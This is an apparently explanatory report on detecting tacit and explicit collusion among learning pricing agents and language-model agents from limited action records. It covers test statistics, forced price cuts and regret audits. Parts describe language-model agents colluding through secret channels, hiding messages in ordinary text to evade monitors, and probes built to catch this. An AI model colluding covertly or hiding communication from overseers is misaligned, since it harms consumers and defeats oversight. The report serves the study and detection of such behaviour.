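# Detecting collusion among large populations of learning agents from limited records of their actions

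## What collusion is and what a monitor can see

Collusion is coordination between two or more parties that benefits them at someone else's expense. The standard example is a cartel, in which rival firms act together to keep prices high and their customers pay more. Software can now take the firms' place in setting prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms had a part in pricing about a third of the roughly 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon's marketplace in 2015. Agents built on language models now also work in groups on tasks such as software development and negotiation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict as the three main ways in which systems of many AI agents can fail.

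A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to reward. Some are small reinforcement learners, which try actions and come to prefer the ones that led to high reward. Others are language models trained in a similar way. A monitor is anyone or anything that tries to detect collusion among such agents from the outside, such as a competition authority, a marketplace operator or another program. The monitor usually works from an action trace, which is a record of what the agents did (prices, bids, moves, edits) without their reasoning or internal state.

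### Two booksellers

Suppose two online shops, A and B, sell the same paperback, much like the pair of booksellers at the start of Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). Each morning, a learning agent in each shop sets the price at €10 or €14. If both charge €10, each shop earns €100 that day. If both charge €14, each earns €150. If one charges €10 and the other €14, the first earns €200 and the second €40.

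On any single morning, €10 is the better choice whatever the other shop does, since €200 beats €150 and €100 beats €40. Both shops charging €10 is therefore the one-shot Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own price alone. This is the competitive benchmark, and *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) calls Nash equilibrium the usual gold standard for competitive outcomes. Profit gain measures how far the shops have moved from that benchmark towards the most they could earn jointly. At an average of €135 a day, each shop earns €35 more than the benchmark out of a possible €50, a profit gain of 70%.

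But the shops meet every morning, so they are playing a repeated game, in which today's price can depend on yesterday's. Suppose B's agent responds to any price cut by A by charging €10 for the next two days. If A cuts, it gains €50 today. On each of the next two days it earns €100 instead of €150, so it loses €100 in total, or slightly less if its agent values tomorrow's money a little below today's. This loss is larger than the gain, so A does better not to cut. With that discounting, a single day of retaliation would not quite deter A, because the loss would be worth slightly less than €50. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) states the general condition, which goes back to the economist Dilip Abreu: the gain from deviating must never exceed the loss from the punishment that follows, for any player at any point, including during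 a punishment. If the players are patient enough, the high price can itself be an equilibrium of the repeated game, which is why the benchmark is defined for a one-shot game.

Collusion is explicit if the two agents, or their owners, exchange messages and settle on €14. It is tacit if they rely only on each other's past prices, and each has learned that a price cut brings two poor days. Simulated pricing agents have learned to collude tacitly without being instructed to. The buyer of the paperback pays €14 in both cases, but the law treats them differently. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, describes current legal theory as centred on explicit agreement, which leaves tacit collusion legal. Harrington argues that programs that arrive at collusive pricing rules without human intervention do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute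 against cartels. A monitor may find messages when collusion is explicit, but must detect tacit collusion from actions alone.

### Why a high price is not proof

Suppose a monitor finds both shops charging €14 for six months. The publisher may have raised its wholesale price, or the book may have won a prize. To know that €10 was the competitive price, the monitor needs data on the shops' costs and the buyers' demand, and it often lacks both.

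Economists disagree about when a price above the competitive benchmark counts as collusion. Harrington reserves the word for strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for deviating. Abada and co-authors, quoted by Bichler and colleagues, respond that the high price harms consumers whatever strategy or learning algorithm produced it. Bichler and colleagues define collusion by the outcome, as any persistent price above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. To show collusion under this definition, a monitor needs a credible benchmark, while Harrington's definition also requires evidence of how the sellers react to each other.

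The two definitions give different results in practice because agents can reach high prices with no means of punishing anyone. A bandit algorithm, one of the simplest kinds of learning agent, observes only the profit from the price it has just set. In the bookshop case, suppose both agents happen to try €14 on the same days and €10 on the same days. Each earns €150 at the high price and €100 at the low one, so it estimates that €14 is more profitable. Neither has observed the €200 it could earn by undercutting. Bichler and colleagues found high prices of this sort in specific cases where every seller ran the same version of one bandit algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes a related mechanism, correlated estimation errors among agents that learn side by side, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. Researchers now call such outcomes "spurious"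 collusion, to distinguish them from "genuine" collusion, which involves punishments.

This distinction is not always clear. In the simulated duopolies in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of runs. In the other runs, though, the gain from cutting was typically a few hundredths of a percent, which a learning agent could easily miss.

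A visible price war is better evidence of collusion than a high price, but it is not conclusive. In a typical price war, one seller cuts its price, the rival follows, and prices then return to their earlier level, leaving the cut unprofitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites a demonstration that this pattern can come from strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes. A full check would have to test every possible deviation. Researchers have done this with two prices, but with fifteen there are too many cases to enumerate.

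Punishment does leave a mark in principle. For two-player games, Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if B's strategy contains a punishment of this kind, B's behaviour after a deviation by A must differ from its behaviour otherwise by some minimum amount. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities: 0 if B behaves identically in both situations, 1 if its behaviour never overlaps. The guaranteed minimum is

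$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{(1-\delta)\,\Delta^*}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},$$

where δ is the weight an agent puts on tomorrow's money relative to today's, Δ* is what the punishment costs the deviator, and the denominator is the range of payoffs in one round. With δ = 0.99 the bookshops give roughly 0.01 × 98.5 / 160, or about 0.006. That is a very weak guarantee, though the actual difference in the example is as large as it can be, because B switches outright from €14 to €10. The larger difficulty is that the theorem concerns the agents' exact strategies, and a monitor has only the trace. When tacit collusion works perfectly nobody cuts, so nobody retaliates, and the trace is a flat line at €14.

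### A general definition

Agents may collude on prices, but also in auctions, card games or code review, and a general definition has to cover all of these. The usual reference, *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023), uses partially observable stochastic games. In such a game, several players act over many rounds, and their actions, together with chance, change the state of the world. Each player sees only part of that state and receives its own reward. A policy is a rule that determines a player's next action from what it has seen, and a joint policy is a set of such rules, one for each player.

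The definition compares two joint policies, a baseline and an alternative. The alternative is weakly collusive relative to the baseline if

- there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and nobody is both,
- every colluder can expect a higher total reward under the alternative than under the baseline, and
- every victim can expect a lower one.

Strong collusion also requires both joint policies to be Nash equilibria of the whole game. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, test only the weak version, reasoning that language models do not necessarily play equilibria. In their four-player bluffing game, two agents with a secret message channel largely stopped challenging each other's bluffs. In one comparison, the pair's mean reward per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while that of the two outsiders fell from 3.89 to 3.06, which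 meets all three conditions for weak collusion.

Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion does not require a secret agreement or an intention to collude, though everyday usage would include both. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they left these out because the harm is the same whether or not the agents act in secret, and because a definition should not require attributing intentions to artificial systems. The definition therefore covers both tacit and explicit collusion.

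Whether an outcome counts as collusive under this definition depends on the baseline. Measured against both shops charging €10, the €14 price is weakly collusive, with the buyers as victims. Measured against a price war at €7, ordinary competition at €10 would also be weakly collusive, since both shops gain and the buyers lose. Anyone using the definition therefore has to justify a baseline, which in markets is usually the one-shot equilibrium. The victims must also be players in the game, so a model of the bookshops has to include the buyers and their losses. Sivachandran and Paleja avoid this requirement by measuring third-party welfare separately, and call an outcome collusive only if that welfare falls below its level under one-shot competition.

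Rose and colleagues raise further objections. They doubt that language models have consistent utilities to compare, point out that agents may swap roles during a game, and think that coordination without any communication should not count as collusion. Their own working definition requires two or more agents to have communicated and then taken actions that an outside party, such as the platform operator, has classed as harmful. Communication includes watching what other agents did earlier, so the definition covers tacit collusion. They wanted to require that the communication caused the harmful act, but dropped this because a monitor can seldom rerun events without the message. Their definition suits a benchmark whose designers have labelled every action. It is less useful for the bookshops, where nobody has labelled €14 as harmful and whether it is harmful is in dispute. For teams that are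 supposed to share a goal, *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead measures collusion by the shortfall from the best result that the whole team could have reached.

### What the monitor does not see

"Partial observability" has two meanings in this literature. In the games of Foxabbott and colleagues, it refers to the players' limited view. From here on, this report uses it for the monitor's limited view. The economists' term "imperfect monitoring" can cause similar confusion, because it refers to how well the sellers can watch one another.

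- It may see only some of the agents. If it sees each one with probability q, independently, it sees both members of a given colluding pair with probability q². At q = 0.3 that is 9%.
- Rounds may be missing. A price cut on Monday and a reaction on Tuesday are evidence only if both days are in the record, and random gaps shrink the number of such pairs by the same square.
- Actions may be coarse. A log of weekly average prices blurs a one-day cut and the retaliation into a slightly cheap week.
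- Costs and demand are usually private, which leaves the competitive benchmark uncertain.
- The agents may have a message channel that the monitor cannot read, or may hide messages inside ordinary-looking text.
- Reasoning and internal activations are available, as a rule, only to whoever runs the model.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) formalizes several of these gaps in one setting. In it, n agents from at least two operators interact over T rounds, and k of them may collude. The monitor sees the text, tool calls and timing of a subset of the agents, but not the weights, activations or private prompts of agents it does not run.

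### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

The monitor uses such a record to choose between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that no agents collude, and the alternative is that some group of agents colludes from some round on. The monitor computes a score from the record and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Three quantities describe how well this works. The false-positive rate is the probability of an alarm when nobody colludes. Power is the probability of an alarm when somebody does. Detection delay is the number of rounds between the start of the collusion and the alarm. If the bookshops begin to collude on day 40 and the alarm comes on day 61, the delay is 21 rounds. A higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but it also reduces power and lengthens the delay.

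The second hypothesis is much vaguer than the first because it does not name the group. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which makes 4 groups for three sellers and 1,048,555 for twenty. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is most powerful against all of these possibilities at once, and think there probably isn't one. Testing many agents also raises the chance of a false alarm, as does testing repeatedly. A monitor that ran a fresh, independent test each day with a 5% false-positive rate would have a 79% chance of accusing an honest pair of shops at least once in thirty days. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the period and the number of agents it covers.

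The false-alarm rate also depends on which honest agents are included in the measurement. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) sets the threshold so that at most a fixed share of honest episodes, mainly 1%, raises an alarm. It deliberately includes honest groups that resemble colluders, such as agents that coordinate in private for legitimate reasons or refuse instructions to collude. A detector calibrated only on agents that never talk to each other would look better than it is. Power also depends on whether a study counts every attempt at collusion or only the successful ones.

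When collusion is rare, most of the alarms from even a good test can be false. Suppose 1 market in 100 is collusive, and a test has 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 10,000 markets, the test flags 90 of the 100 collusive ones and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct. Perfect power would raise that share only to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate would raise it to 48% at a rate of 1% and to 90% at a rate of 0.1%. A monitor that screens many markets should therefore put most of its effort into lowering the false-positive rate. A second test on the flagged markets also helps, provided it does not fail for the same reason as the first. If a rise in the price of paper set off the first alarm, another test on the same prices may well give the same false alarm.

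Attempts to detect collusion differ in how many agents are involved, what the monitor sees, and whether it may intervene. Most experiments involve only a few agents, and much of the work on large populations is theoretical. The monitor may see as little as one seller's price record or as much as the activations inside every model. Being able to intervene can make up for seeing little. A regulator allowed only to read the bookshops' price log could wait years for a price cut, whereas one that may order shop A to charge €10 for a day will see shop B's reaction the next morning.

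## Pricing agents: how collusion is learned and how it changes with the number of sellers

Whether shop B responds to a forced price cut depends on what its agent has learned from earlier rounds. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that agents can learn to respond to such a cut without being told to. Its agents use Q-learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning.

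### How a Q-learning agent sets prices

A Q-learning agent keeps a table. Each row stands for a state, which in a pricing game is usually the list of prices that all sellers charged in the last round. Each column stands for a price the agent could charge next. The cell Q(s, a) holds the agent's current estimate of the total profit, with later rounds discounted, from charging price a in state s and the best prices it knows after that. In every round the agent

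1. finds the row for the current state s,
2. charges the price with the highest estimate in that row or, with a small probability ε, a price picked at random,
3. observes its profit π and the new state s′, and
4. updates the cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one new experience moves the old estimate. As before, δ is the weight on the next round's money. The other cells don't change.

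Take the bookshops again, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the values in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. If both shops charge €14 for ever, each earns €150 a day, which is worth 150/0.05 = €3,000 today. Suppose A's agent still values undercutting at €3,100, an estimate left over from a time when B did not retaliate. It charges €10 and earns €200. The new state is "A €10, B €14", and the best cell for that state is only €2,900, because B now retaliates. The updated estimate is 0.85 × 3,100 + 0.15 × (200 + 0.95 × 2,900), or about €3,078, so undercutting still looks better than staying at €14. If nothing else changes, the estimate falls below €3,000 after eight such trials, and the agent stops undercutting without having any concept of a cartel or a punishment.

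The example holds B's behaviour fixed, but in a real market B's agent is learning too, so the value of each cell keeps changing. No general theorem guarantees that two such agents will converge, so researchers study them in simulations.

### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit and a choice of 15 prices. Demand follows a logit formula, under which buyers shift gradually towards the cheaper product and some stop buying as prices rise:

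$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{\sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25} + 1}.$$

In this market, which many later studies also use, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price about 1.93. With 15 × 15 states and 15 prices, each agent's table has 3,375 cells. The agents began by choosing prices entirely at random and gradually experimented less. A session ended once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. This took 850,000 rounds on average at mid-range settings.

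The profit gain was between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and 85% in the main experiment. As a check, Calvano and colleagues also ran agents for which punishment could not work. Agents with δ = 0.35, which give little weight to future profits, reached a profit gain of only 16%, and much of that may come from the coarse grid of prices. Agents with no memory of past prices had a profit gain only slightly above what the grid alone would explain.

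They then forced one agent, for a single round, to charge the price that was best for that round alone. In sessions that had settled at a price of 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The agent forced to cut its price lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the forced cut was small, both agents went on to charge less than the cut price before raising their prices again, which would be unlikely if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance.

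This test can identify collusion where a price level cannot. Suppose shop B has charged €14 every day. It may charge €14 whatever its rivals do, it may have costs that make €14 the competitive price, or it may be ready to retaliate if shop A cuts its price. If A drops to €10 for a day, the first kind of shop does nothing and the third retaliates. The second also lowers its price somewhat if it maximises only today's profit. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in the logit market such a seller lowers its price by 29–44% of its rival's cut, so only a larger response can be evidence of punishment.

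A monitor in the field can seldom run the test, because it would need the power to set a seller's price or a seller willing to lose money. Even then, costs or demand may change on the same day, and the other agents may learn from the intervention. In a simulation, the experimenter can compare the market with an exact copy in which no seller cut its price. For an agent that nobody can copy, Tran and Yu suggest that an auditor could build a replica of its market or compare price cuts across similar markets, though the error margins would be wider. An operator that hosts the sellers' agents on its own platform is in a better position than an outside authority. Most other monitors have to rely on tests of a seller's ordinary record.

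### Do language-model sellers punish?

Tran and Yu tested sellers built on language models by forcing a price cut. They cloned a running market, lowered one seller's price in the clone by 10%, and gave both copies the same random draws, so the copies differed only in the cut and some noise from the models' servers. To check the method, they also tested Q-learning agents, which answered the most profitable one-round cut with a cut 1.3 times as large. Of nine language models given instructions but no training in the game, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched the full 10% but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several models wrote about price wars but never started one.

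Tran and Yu's results for trained models matter more to a monitor that sees only prices. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against two kinds of scripted rival. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high. Against one that kept undercutting, it learned to match the cuts. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost in nearly every round and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first pair, neither seller reacted when the other was forced to cut its price, so a cut was profitable. In the second pair, each seller matched the other's cut, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. No test on the prices alone could have distinguished the two pairs, because the prices barely varied.

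When prices do vary, they can still be misleading evidence of collusion. Fish and co-authors took a positive link between a seller's price and its rival's previous price as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu later found the same link with a model whose only goal was the current round's profit, so it had no reason to punish its rival.

The forced-cut test also has limits. If the cut lasts only one round, the test would miss a seller that punishes only repeated cuts. Frick also checked in simulations whether cuts that were unprofitable for one round became profitable when repeated. After five rounds, 83% of them were still unprofitable.

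### The incomplete-learning objection

The high prices may also be "spurious", like those of the bandit algorithms that never discovered that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues made this objection to an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning agents restricted output, which kept prices high. Agents without memory restricted it even more than agents with memory, although they had no way to punish anyone. Other economists have since made the same objection to Q-learning more generally. In a variant from Asker and co-authors, the agent uses an economic model to estimate what every price would have earned in each round, and updates its estimates for all prices at once. Frick reports that these agents learn much faster and typically end up at the competitive price.

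There is good evidence that incomplete learning happens. Frick tried another standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which reached a profit gain above 80% in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a profit gain of 57% among agents that had fixed partners but could not see their partners' prices, and so could not respond directly to a price cut.

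Calvano and colleagues reply that their agents had very little left to learn. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, each agent's behaviour along the path of play was the best possible response to the other's. Over all sessions, an agent could have gained only 0.2% on average by switching to its best response. Across the settings they tried, harsher punishment was also correlated with higher profit, at 0.76. Frick adds that agents can learn punishments without Q-learning's slow, cell-by-cell updates. His soft actor-critic agents, which use neural networks to generalise from one price to nearby ones, learned them within 50,000 rounds in some runs.

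The objection therefore does not account for the punishments in the forced-cut experiments, but it is stronger when applied to how long learning takes. If sellers change prices every hour, 850,000 rounds take 97 years and 50,000 take almost six. Agents would be unlikely to finish learning on the live market alone, though their owners could train them in simulation first. However, Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise long before the agents finish learning.

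### From two sellers to ten

In theory, collusion becomes harder as sellers are added, because each one's share of the joint profit shrinks while the gain from undercutting the others grows. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Part of the decline may come from poorer learning, because each agent's table grew from 3,375 cells to about 50,000 and then to more than 750,000, while the time spent exploring did not increase. With more exploration, three sellers reached about 75%. Punishments were also longer and generally harsher with more than two sellers. Early laboratory studies with human sellers found tacit collusion often with two, rarely with three and almost never with four or more, though later results are less clear-cut.

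Frick's results are lower but show the same trend. With a third seller, the share of forced price cuts that were unprofitable fell from 36% to 30%. With four sellers, punishments took about 100,000 rounds to make a sizeable share of cuts unprofitable.

Collusion between language models changes less regularly with the number of sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) put two to five sellers based on DeepSeek-R1 in one market. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. These price rises are not comparable with profit gains or even, strictly, with each other, because the most that collusion can raise the price depends on the number of sellers. In the logit market above, full collusion would raise the price by about 31% with two sellers, 46% with three and 54% with four. If the market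 in Keppo and colleagues' experiment is similar, some of the increase from two sellers to three reflects this higher maximum, and collusion fell more sharply from three sellers to four than the price rises did. Three sellers also took longer than two to settle on a high price.

Two other experiments with language models are evidence against a simple decline in collusion as the number of sellers grows. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), three sellers of one type ended at a price of 0.26, while four reached the highest price allowed, 0.36, and held it from round 74. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers with different models and found profit gains from −15% to 79%, depending on the model. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) has the largest markets, with up to ten simulated sellers. It mixes "oblivious" sellers, which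 learn without regard to their rivals' prices, with "informed" ones. It proves that these markets converge to the competitive outcome under certain conditions, and its simulations still converge when one of these conditions fails.

| Study | Sellers' agents | Measure | 2 sellers | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning | Profit gain | 85% | 64% | 56% | – | – |
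| Frick | Soft actor-critic | Profit gain | about 30% | about 25% | lower | – | – |
| Keppo and colleagues | Copies of one language model | Price above competitive level | 22% | 36% | 11% | 3% | – |
| *How language model agents reshape price competition* | Language-model agents of one type | Final price (maximum 0.36) | – | 0.26 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Lee | Four copies of one language model | Profit gain | – | – | −15% to 79% | – | – |
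| *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* | One oblivious seller, the rest informed | Outcome | – | competitive | – | competitive | competitive |

Tacit collusion among three or four sellers is thus well documented in simulations. There is little evidence on markets with more than four sellers, and it points towards competition. In Lee's experiment with four sellers, though, the choice of model made more difference than adding two sellers did in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

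### Mixed populations

Sellers in a real market are unlikely to run identical software, and a mixture might coordinate less well. Lee tested this with the cheapest models from four providers, in markets with four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds, and the sellers could not communicate. In the single-model markets, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and −15% for GPT.

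The figure for GPT sellers is negative because their prices mostly drifted upwards, to an average of 2.62 against a monopoly price of 2.05, and drove buyers away, not because the sellers competed. A monitor that measured only profit would classify this market as competitive, even though its customers paid more than a cartel would charge.

Mixing models reduced collusion in some markets but not in others. Gemini with Claude had the highest profit gain, 92%, and Gemini with DeepSeek reached 73%. Claude with DeepSeek reached only 33%, and the market with one of each model reached 2%. Lee traces the difference to the opening rounds. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, prices then fell for about 30 rounds, and after that these two models rarely changed their prices. A market that included two Gemini sellers tended to stop at a higher price. The evidence for any single combination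 is weak, because none of the seven mixing effects remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons in Lee's main test. The drop in the fully mixed market is the most reliable effect, since it was almost the same size in two separate batches of runs and remains significant after correction in a second test.

In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their price after about half of all new undercuts by a rival. Later they did so only about one time in five, so a monitor that started after round 30 would record high prices and very little response to undercuts. The weak response also suggests that inertia, more than fear of retaliation, keeps the price up in these markets, which fits Tran and Yu's finding that few language models punish.

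The seller that raises the price also gains less than the one that follows. In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less on average and had a profit gain of 87%, against 59% for the Gemini sellers. A monitor that looked for the most profitable seller would therefore find the follower.

The price rise also depends on how the sellers differ. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with one told to consider only the short run, the rise fell from 22% to 10%. Giving one seller less data than the other cut it to 7%. When a language model faced a Q-learning agent, prices rose 2% if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% if it was still learning. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one left the rise at 21%, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

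### Hundreds of sellers

None of these experiments has more than ten sellers, so what one can say about hundreds rests on theory and on extrapolation from small markets. The simplest theoretical case has n sellers of identical products who share the monopoly profit Π equally. A seller that undercuts slightly takes almost all of Π for one round. If the others respond with competitive prices for ever, it earns nothing from then on. Staying in the cartel is worth Π/(n(1 − δ)), so cheating does not pay as long as

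$$\delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.95 for twenty and 0.995 for two hundred. At a weight of 0.995 per hour, money a week away would be worth less than half its value today. An agent that reprices every hour should discount the future much less than that and easily meet the highest threshold, so impatience alone does not rule out collusion among hundreds of sellers.

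Learning is a more serious obstacle. With n sellers and 15 possible prices, a Q-learning agent that remembers every seller's last price needs a table of 15ⁿ⁺¹ cells. For ten sellers that is about 8.6 trillion, and the agent could never visit more than a tiny fraction of them. It could keep its table small by responding only to the lowest or the average price. But one seller's price cut barely moves an average over hundreds of sellers, and a response to the lowest price punishes everyone for one seller's cut. Neural networks and language models need no such table, but it is unknown whether they would learn to coordinate in such large numbers.

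Whether sellers keep meeting the same rivals may affect collusion more than the total number of sellers. In the reference setting of *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, agents that could see their partners' prices had a profit gain of 66% if they kept the same partners and 37% if the experimenters reshuffled them. With prices hidden, the figures were 57% and 14%. A large population whose members constantly face new rivals should therefore collude less than one in which the same few sellers keep meeting, as they might in a single town or product category. This evidence suggests that a market with hundreds of sellers is more likely to contain small colluding groups among many sellers that don't collude than a single cartel of all sellers.

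## Tests that use one seller's record

A monitor with data from only one seller can look for signs of collusion in that seller's profits, though it cannot compare prices across sellers. When sellers collude, each gives up the extra profit it could make, at least for a while, by undercutting the others. Two kinds of test estimate this forgone profit. Both require data on what the seller sold or earned at each price, which a public price list does not include.

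### Retraining one algorithm

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that a regulator could not prevent collusion just by inspecting pricing algorithms' inputs and prohibiting algorithms that base their price on rivals' past prices. Harrington had suggested that the law could impose this prohibition in a market as simple as the one Calvano and colleagues simulated. Courthoud simulated two Q-learning agents with five possible prices each, and each could see only its own last price. Over 100 simulations, their prices and profits still ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

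When Courthoud forced one agent to undercut, the rival could not see the cut and kept its price high. The agent that had undercut then lowered its own price further, earned less for a few rounds, and returned to the high price. Courthoud calls this self-punishment. This behavior persists because an agent near the end of its learning rarely experiments, so it tries a lower price for only one round at a time. It then follows its own table through the unprofitable rounds, so the cut appears unprofitable. To discover that steady undercutting is profitable, the agent would have to pick the lower price at random several times in a row.

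Such strategies are stable only as long as nobody starts learning afresh, which suggests a test:

1. Choose one agent and freeze the strategies of all the others.
2. Reset the chosen agent's exploration, so that it tries prices at random again.
3. Let it learn until its prices settle.
4. Compare its new strategy and profit with the old ones.

If the others charge the one-shot equilibrium price whatever happens, the retrained agent has nothing to exploit and should return to its old price. In Courthoud's simulations, the retrained agent earned more when the two agents had been colluding, whether or not they could see each other's prices, and it kept its old strategy against a rival that always charged the competitive price.

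A regulator could not easily run this test on a live market, because retraining costs the firm money and every rival would have to stop learning in the meantime. Testing in a laboratory copy of the market may not help. Eschenbaum and Zahn found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that collusion consistently broke down when they moved trained algorithms to a new environment, so an algorithm that colludes in its own market could look competitive in the laboratory.

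Courthoud therefore replaces retraining with a calculation from one seller's record. Each time the agent tried a price at random, it ran a small natural experiment, and the record shows what followed. For every state s and price a, the monitor finds the most recent occasion on which the agent charged a in state s, and notes the profit π̂ and the next state ŝ′. It then solves

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat\pi(s,a) + \delta \max_{a'} \hat Q(\hat s', a').$$

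The best price in each row of this table is what the agent should charge if the market keeps responding as it did in the record. If the agent charges different prices, the monitor has grounds for suspicion.

In the simulations, the recalculated strategy set lower prices than the original when the agents had been colluding, and was the same as the original against the competitive rival. The evidence on profits was weaker. Agents that could not see their rival's price seemed to earn more, though the results were noisy, and agents that could see it did not gain significantly. Courthoud suspects that the calculation overfits the data.

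Courthoud reports the results as distributions over the simulations and sets no threshold for an alarm, so the test has no published power or false-positive rate. The project page for *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* describes the test as "extremely successful" in a controlled setting but gives no figures.

The check for false alarms also looks too easy, because old observations are as good as new ones when the rival always charges the same price, but not when it is still learning. In Courthoud's set-up, an agent still picks a random price in about 1.8% of rounds after a million rounds. Suppose a state arises only when both sellers pick particular prices at random, and the monitor needs to know what a third random choice would have earned there. That combination comes up about once in 20 million rounds, so the latest observation of it was probably made early in the learning, when the rival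 was charging random prices and not punishing price cuts. A calculation based on such observations could make price cuts look profitable when they no longer are, in honest markets as well as collusive ones. Courthoud's slides report no meaningful change for learning agents that put no weight on future profit, but the next state doesn't matter to those agents, so out-of-date reactions cannot mislead the calculation.

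Retraining can miss the most disciplined cartels. If a cartel's punishment strategy is a true equilibrium of the repeated game, a retrained agent cannot earn more by deviating, so the cartel passes the test. Calvano and colleagues' agents were already close to their best responses, so retraining them would reveal little. The test should work better on collusion that is further from equilibrium, and it would also flag "spurious" collusion, where a rival charges too much because it never learned to undercut.

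### Calibrated regret

The second approach compares what the seller earned with what it would have earned at other prices if everyone else had behaved exactly as they did, so it does not require reconstructing how rivals react. The amount by which the seller fell short is called regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators require proof, from a pricing algorithm's own data, that its regret is low.

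Suppose shop A buys its paperback for €6 and can sell it for €10, €12 or €14. A can tell quiet days from busy ones. Given the prices shop B charged, A's sales and profits would have been as follows.

| A's price | Copies sold, quiet day | Profit, quiet day | Copies sold, busy day | Profit, busy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 20 | €80 | 28 | €112 |
| €12 | 9 | €54 | 24 | €144 |
| €14 | 5 | €40 | 15 | €120 |

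Over 100 days, A charged €10 on the 50 quiet days and €14 on the 50 busy ones, and earned €100 a day on average. No single price would have earned more: €10 every day gives €96, €12 gives €99 and €14 gives €80. A therefore has no external regret, which is the simplest measure and compares the seller's profit with that of the best fixed price. But on every day that A charged €14, it would have earned €24 more at €12. Replacing each €14 with €12 would have raised the average by €12 a day, and no replacement for €10 would have helped. A's calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is €12 a day. In general,

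$$R(c) = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big],$$

where p_t is the price in round t, x_t(p) is what the seller would have sold at price p in that round, c is its cost per unit, and σ is a replacement rule such as "€12 for every €14, otherwise no change". If the algorithm draws its prices at random, the audit averages over the probabilities as well.

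Calibrated regret allows a seller to act on what it knows. Two hotels that both raise their prices on weekdays because business travellers are in town have correlated prices, but each may be responding as well as it can to demand. External regret also allows this, but it can miss collusion. A seller can earn so much from its private knowledge of quiet days that no fixed price beats its record, even while it colludes on busy days. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs an example without private knowledge, in which one seller steers another into high prices for a sizeable share of the rounds and neither ends up with external regret.

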